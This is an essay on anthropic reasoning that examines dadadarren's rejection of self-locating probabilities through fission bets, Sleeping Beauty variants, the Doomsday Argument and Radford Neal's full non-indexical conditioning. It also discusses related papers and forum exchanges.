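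benjamincosman's next example is harder to answer. Two machines look identical. One pays $1,000 if you press "I am L", and the other pays $999 if you press "I am not L". The experimenter puts the first in front of L and the second in front of R. dadadarren has no advice, as before. Now the experimenter decides to toss a coin and swap the machines if it lands heads. It lands tails, so the machines stay where they are. Would this idle toss change his advice? dadadarren said that it would. The machine in front of him would now be equally likely to be either one, so he would press "I am L" for the extra dollar.

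That is reasonable until he sees the coin. If I am L, I have a 50% chance of getting the $1,000 machine, and if I am R, I have the same chance, so I don't need to know who I am. But in the example he sees that the coin landed tails. From then on, the $1,000 machine is in front of me if and only if I am L, so a 50% chance of having that machine requires a 50% chance of being L. To be consistent, he should withdraw his advice as soon as the coin lands.

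In the original games, any copy could also toss a coin to choose between the two answers. Whichever copy it is, it would then have a 50% chance of being right and an expected payment of about $500. This is less than the $749.25 in the second game, but it doesn't require the copy to assume that it is a random one. So dadadarren should accept at least one way for a copy to reason about its own winnings.

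### Decisions without a memory

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer told dadadarren that self-locating probabilities "can certainly be useful in decision making", though he excluded the Doomsday Argument. He cited his work with Caspar Oesterheld. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a car whose AI takes over in an emergency and keeps no record of doing so. Half of all drivers are good and have one emergency while they own the car. The other half are bad and have two. The problem is to determine how likely the driver is to be good when the AI takes over. This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any other waking. Some people answer 1/2 and others 1/3.

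Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, roughly speaking, either answer can lead to good decisions, so an agent's decisions may not show which answer is wrong. An agent that answers 1/3 does well with causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes. An agent that answers 1/2 does well with evidential decision theory, which also counts what the choice is evidence for, including what the same agent will do at the other waking.

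The choice of decision theory matters for dadadarren, who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and keeps it at 1/2 after the sleeper learns that it is Monday, the day of the first waking. *simple dutch books versus sleeping beauty halfers* constructs a pair of bets against that combination. At every waking, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $8 on tails. On Monday, after telling the sleeper the day, the bookmaker offers a second bet that loses $11 on heads and wins $15 on tails. If heads has probability 1/2, each bet seems worth taking on its own. But if she takes them all, she loses $1 either way, because on heads she wins $10 and loses $11, and on tails she loses $8 twice and wins $15.

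She avoids the loss by remembering that she will take the first bet twice if the coin lands tails. A policy of accepting it is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $16 = −$3, so she should refuse. An evidential decision theorist reaches this answer, and so can dadadarren. The calculation uses the coin's probability and the number of wakings, not the probability that today is Monday. He gave the same kind of answer about the car. Once you decide whether a bad driver's two emergencies should count twice or once, the proportions of drivers and emergencies determine the best policy, and nobody has to ask which particular waking this is.

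Some later research fits this answer well. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) take the best policy chosen in advance as the standard and look for reasonable self-locating beliefs that would make causal decision theory agree with it.

But finding the best policy in advance can be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove that it is NP-hard in general for agents that forget, so no efficient method is known. They also show that the best policy always meets the conditions for a stable choice under causal decision theory, when the agent assigns probabilities using the reasoning that gives 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. Programmers can search for such policies with gradient descent, which improves a policy in small steps but may settle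 on one that isn't the best. Self-locating probabilities therefore have a practical use even if they describe no fact about which waking this is.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also consider dadadarren's more basic complaint, and grant that one can hold that people simply exist across space and time and that nothing is "sampling" their experiences. In reply they cite the philosopher Benj Hellie, who argues that this neutral picture leaves out the viewpoint each of us has, so we can reasonably ask "why this one?" dadadarren agrees about the viewpoint but thinks the question has no answer. The decision problems don't settle that dispute, because the person in them has the same goal at every waking, such as a safe car or a larger bank balance. In the fission games, each copy keeps its own winnings, and a copy that cares only about itself still needs a reason to treat the average result across copies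 as its own prospects.

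## Must anyone who rejects the self-sampling assumption accept its main rival?

dadadarren wants to reject the SSA without accepting the SIA. According to *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, nobody can do this and still escape the Doomsday Argument. Its author argues that every view except the SIA leads to that argument, and to stranger conclusions as well.

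One of the strangest consequences of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) comes from a thought experiment by Bostrom. Adam and Eve are the only people, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If no deer comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people out of billions, which would be a huge coincidence under the SSA. He can therefore rest and expect a deer. Bostrom accepts this, though he denies that Adam's plan would cause the deer to appear.

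The paper calls it absurd and offers a less exotic version. In a world with few other threats, a device will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If survival would make the human total a thousand times larger, doomsday reasoning raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%. The SIA leaves it at 2%, and the paper argues that nothing else can. By the usual doomsday calculation, your early birth favours a total of 100 billion people over one of 100 quadrillion by a million to one. To end at even odds, you must start by favouring the larger total by a million to one because it has more people, as the SIA requires.

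In another version, Adam has amnesia and doesn't know that he is the first human. He thinks the first human is equally likely to have no descendants or enough to bring the total number of humans to 10 billion. Then a voice from heaven tells him that he is Adam. He was certain to be Adam if the first human has no descendants, and very unlikely to be Adam otherwise, so without the SIA he should now be almost sure that he will have none.

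In a 2020 dissertation, Builes defended a way to reject the self-sampling assumption without accepting its main rival. Adam may think he is unlikely to be first if there are many people, and still give even odds to the smaller and larger totals when he learns that he is first. The paper's author replies with the principle behind Leslie's amnesia chamber. Learning that he wasn't first would have made Adam certain of the larger total, so learning that he was first must make it less likely.

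dadadarren also stays at even odds, but he can escape this proof as he did in God's Coin Toss, by denying that "I am the first human" ever had a probability.

He has to mean that there is no probability, not just that nobody knows it. If Adam had some unknown probability *q* of being first among 10 billion people, the formula from God's Coin Toss would give the smaller total a probability of 1/(1 + *q*) after the voice speaks. This is more than 1/2 for every *q* between 0 and 1, so even someone who didn't know *q* should lean towards the smaller total.

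If dadadarren can hold this position, his results for the deer and the number 47 match the SIA's. His view also handles past events better than the SIA does. Suppose a poker game a century ago made the universe infinite if it produced many royal flushes, and left it finite otherwise. Under the SIA, you should be confident that the royal flushes happened. The paper's author accepts this, because we often believe improbable things about the past on strong present evidence. On dadadarren's view, your existence isn't evidence about the game, so the royal flushes remain improbable.

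### Does the SIA need a reference class?

In a comment on dadadarren's 2020 post, ike gave another reason to prefer the SIA. The SSA can give different answers for different reference classes, but ike said that the SIA doesn't need one, because you count only beings whose experience is indistinguishable from yours. dadadarren replied that the SIA treats you as a draw from all possible observers, and that this set is a reference class, even though its exact boundaries cancel out.

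Suppose that under some hypothesis the class has *n* members, of whom *m* are in exactly your situation. The SIA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by *n*, and learning your situation multiplies it by *m*/*n*. The *n* cancels, leaving a factor of *m* whatever the class. ike is right that nobody has to choose a class, which is an advantage over the SSA. But this doesn't show that you were drawn from one, which is what dadadarren disputes.

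Another commenter, cubefox, objected that evidence can support a hypothesis only if the evidence wasn't already certain. I can't doubt "I exist", so it seems unable to support the hypothesis of a larger population. "cubefox exists" could have been false, but an outsider could state that fact just as well. cubefox suspected that ike was using Radford Neal's method instead, which leaves out "I".

### Sleeping Beauty

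The same dispute arises over the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the standard version, the waking that always happens is on Monday, and the extra one, if the coin lands tails, is on Tuesday. There are three main answers:

| | Heads on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfers who follow the philosopher David Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers, including dadadarren | 1/2 | 1/2 |

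Thirders give the three possible wakings equal probability, as the SIA does. Lewis gives heads 1/2 and divides the other half between the two tails wakings, which is the SSA's answer. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. But the researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so, as in the example of Adam and the deer, she would be too confident about a chance event that hasn't happened yet, giving a fair coin a 2/3 probability of landing heads.

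Double halfers avoid that result, but they need a reason not to update. One proposal, the Halfer Rule, is to eliminate only the complete histories that your evidence contradicts and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. Learning that it is Monday eliminates neither heads nor tails, so both stay at 1/2.

In Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015), researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she doesn't know which day it is. If she sees heads, how probable is it that the two coins landed the same way?

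The answer should be 1/2, since one fair coin's result is no evidence about the other's. But the Halfer Rule eliminates only tails-tails and leaves heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads equally likely, which makes the answer 1/3. By symmetry, it would also be 1/3 if she saw tails. So Beauty knows on Sunday, when her probability is 1/2, that it will fall to 1/3 whatever she sees. She also knows that it will return to 1/2 as soon as someone tells her the day.

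dadadarren replies that he doesn't use the Halfer Rule. Today's toss is a random event, and seeing its result tells Beauty nothing about the other day's toss, so he answers 1/2. This reply succeeds. Whether today is Monday or Tuesday, the unseen coin has an even chance of matching, so she doesn't need a probability for the day.

An example by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum causes him more trouble. In it, the researchers toss a coin on Tuesday as well as Monday, but the second toss has no effect on Beauty. When she wakes, how probable is it that *today's* coin will land heads?

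Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, derives the double halfer's answer. If Monday's coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, so today's coin is Monday's coin and lands heads. This contributes 1/2. Today's coin also lands heads if Monday's lands tails, Tuesday's lands heads and today is Tuesday. Let *t* be the probability that today is Tuesday, given tails on Monday and heads on Tuesday. Then:

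P(today's coin lands heads) = 1/2 + 1/4 × *t*

Any *t* above zero makes this more than 1/2, even though Beauty could be holding the fair coin in her hand.

In *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, Pust replies that thirders have a similar problem, because they too can derive two conflicting answers from the known chances. Ackermans objects that one of those derivations assumes Monday's coin has a 1/2 probability of heads, which thirders deny. Thirders' own figures produce no conflict, because heads on Monday contributes 1/3 and a Tuesday waking contributes half of 1/3, for a total of 1/2.

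dadadarren thinks Titelbaum refutes other double halfers because they give "today is Tuesday" a probability above zero, while he gives it none. But if *t* doesn't exist, the equation has no answer. Nor can he simply say that today's coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, as he did in Conitzer's example. With Monday's coin also at 1/2, that would make *t* zero, and *t* is supposed not to exist.

To be consistent, he has to say that a fair, untossed coin in Beauty's hand has no probability of landing heads. His test of repeating the experiment from the first-person perspective gives the same result, because nothing would make her share of heads settle at any particular value between 1/2 and 3/4. Refusing to assign self-locating probabilities let him keep the ordinary chance of a future event in the case of Adam's deer, but here it forces him to give that chance up, whereas the thirder keeps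 it.

### Conditioning on everything except "I"

Radford Neal, a professor at the University of Toronto, rejects the Doomsday Argument without treating anyone as a random draw. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you use everything you know but state it without words like "I" or "now", so your evidence is that someone exists with exactly your memories and perceptions.

People born thousands of years from now won't have your memories of the early twenty-first century. Someone with those memories is therefore equally likely to exist whether humanity ends at 200 billion people or 200 trillion, so your birth rank gives you no reason to favour the smaller total.

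In Sleeping Beauty, FNC gives heads a probability of 1/3. Suppose each waking has a tiny probability *ε* of producing exactly what Beauty now perceives, down to an itch in her toe and a fly on the wall. The probability that such a waking occurs is *ε* if the coin lands heads and almost 2*ε* if it lands tails, so tails becomes about twice as likely as heads. The forum post *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* endorses Neal's analysis as the only one its author had found that applies probability theory properly and uses all the relevant information.

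You can reject the SSA without adopting the SIA's imaginary draw, but it is harder to avoid the SIA's preference for more observers. Under FNC, a more populous universe still gains probability, because someone with your exact memories is more likely to exist in it. Neal assumes that the universe is small enough for duplicates to be unlikely. He says the method would be useless in a universe so large that nearly every set of memories occurs somewhere.

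dadadarren had tried to show that using all your information can lead you astray. He imagined an island where every family has two children. Families with at least one boy raise a flag, and only a boy may answer the door. If you pick a family with a flag, the probability of two boys is 1/3. A boy opens the door, as you knew one would, and tells you that he is the older child. dadadarren reasoned that you now know the older child is a boy, which raises the probability of two boys to 1/2. "Younger" would have done the same, so you should have believed 1/2 before knocking, which is absurd. He concluded that you should ignore such incidental details.

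Neal found the mistake. Asking the boy at the door whether he is the older child is different from asking a neighbour whether the older child is a boy. The calculation has to use the chance of hearing "older" from whoever opened the door:

| Younger child, older child | Probability before he answers | Chance that he says "older" | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy, boy | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
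| Boy, girl | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Girl, boy | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The probability of two boys stays at 1/3, so using all the information causes no error. dadadarren agreed and admitted he had been wrong to say such details can't be used, but he still held that they don't change the answer if you use them correctly.

Neal and dadadarren continued to disagree about Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the researchers put up blue paper on one day and red on the other, at random, and Beauty sees blue. Neal takes her evidence to be that a waking with blue paper occurs, which has probability 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. dadadarren takes it to be that *this* waking has blue paper, which has probability 1/2 either way, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

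The island example can't settle this, because Neal and dadadarren agree on how the boy came to the door. Neal's rule of using all the evidence might seem to favour dadadarren, since "this waking is blue" includes more than "some waking is blue". But Neal doubts that the extra evidence makes sense, and says that no ordinary reasoning requires it.

### When is a person really a random sample?

Ape in the coat, another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, also rejects both the SSA and the SIA, but keeps some self-locating probabilities. On this view you should model the process that put you where you are, and treat yourself as a random sample only if that describes the process well. Under dadadarren's 2022 post, Ape in the coat compared two cases:

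- You split into ten people, of whom nine wake in red rooms and one in a blue room. The odds that you will see red are 9 to 1.
- A fair coin decides whether you become nine people in red rooms or stay one person in a blue room. The odds are 1 to 1, because the coin decides the colour.

If an alien split you in two, Ape in the coat would give you a 1/2 chance of being either copy, just as you would give heads a 1/2 chance if you knew a coin was unfair but not which side it favoured. dadadarren replied that such coins, taken together, would land heads half the time, whereas nothing about the split supports any particular probability. He also warned that once you accept self-locating probabilities, the paradoxes are "only a Bayesian update away".

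God's Coin Toss supports the warning. By the rule in the second case, the probability of heads is 50% when you wake. If you then follow the first case and spread the tails probability evenly over 1,000 rooms, learning that you are in the first ten raises the probability of heads to 99%. To avoid this result, Ape in the coat would have to explain why splitting a person makes each copy a random sample but creating people in numbered rooms doesn't.

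Ape in the coat makes the same causal point about real births that dadadarren made about birthdays: your parents couldn't have had you in another era. Ape in the coat also extends this point to all your ancestors. A random birth rank would make sense only if souls existed before bodies and something distributed them across history.

Ape in the coat thought this agreed in substance with dadadarren's view, but dadadarren strongly disagreed. He thinks the Doomsday Argument is about whose perspective is yours, so causal facts about your body don't answer it.

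A commenter imagines people who grow up in eggs and know nothing about parents or reproduction. Ape in the coat would prefer to make no judgement about these people's place in history or, if forced to make one, would give equal weight to the SSA, the SIA and the view that there is no random draw. But dadadarren's objection would apply to them unchanged, because it doesn't depend on biology.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* answers the causal objection the same way it answers the case of Leslie's prisoner, by appealing to ordinary ignorance. If someone gets ten royal flushes in a row, you should suspect cheating even if you think everything happens by necessity. This is correct, but the objection has a better form. Your parents would have had you whether or not a catastrophe kills everyone a thousand years later, so your birth is equally probable on both hypotheses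 and isn't evidence for either.

FNC defeats the Doomsday Argument in the same way. The commenter avturchin noticed the resemblance, but Ape in the coat rejects FNC because it gives an answer of 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty.

The forum post *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* makes a bolder objection, that nobody can define a random sample of all humans until humanity is extinct, because the sample depends on events that haven't happened. This claim is too strong. The Doomsday Argument depends on how probable your birth rank would be if 200 billion humans ever lived, and how probable it would be if 200 trillion did. We can sensibly ask both questions today, even if neither has the answer that Carter and Leslie give.

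In the discussion below that post, one commenter imagined taking ticket number 20 in a shop that was getting busier, and asked whether this was a reason to expect it to close soon. Another described a town where half the shops close at five and restart their numbering each day, while the other half never close. If you walk into a shop at random and get a low number, it probably closes at five. This inference is sound, but it depends on your walking in at random, after an unknown number of other customers. If Ape in the coat is right about how people come to exist, people don't enter history at random like this.
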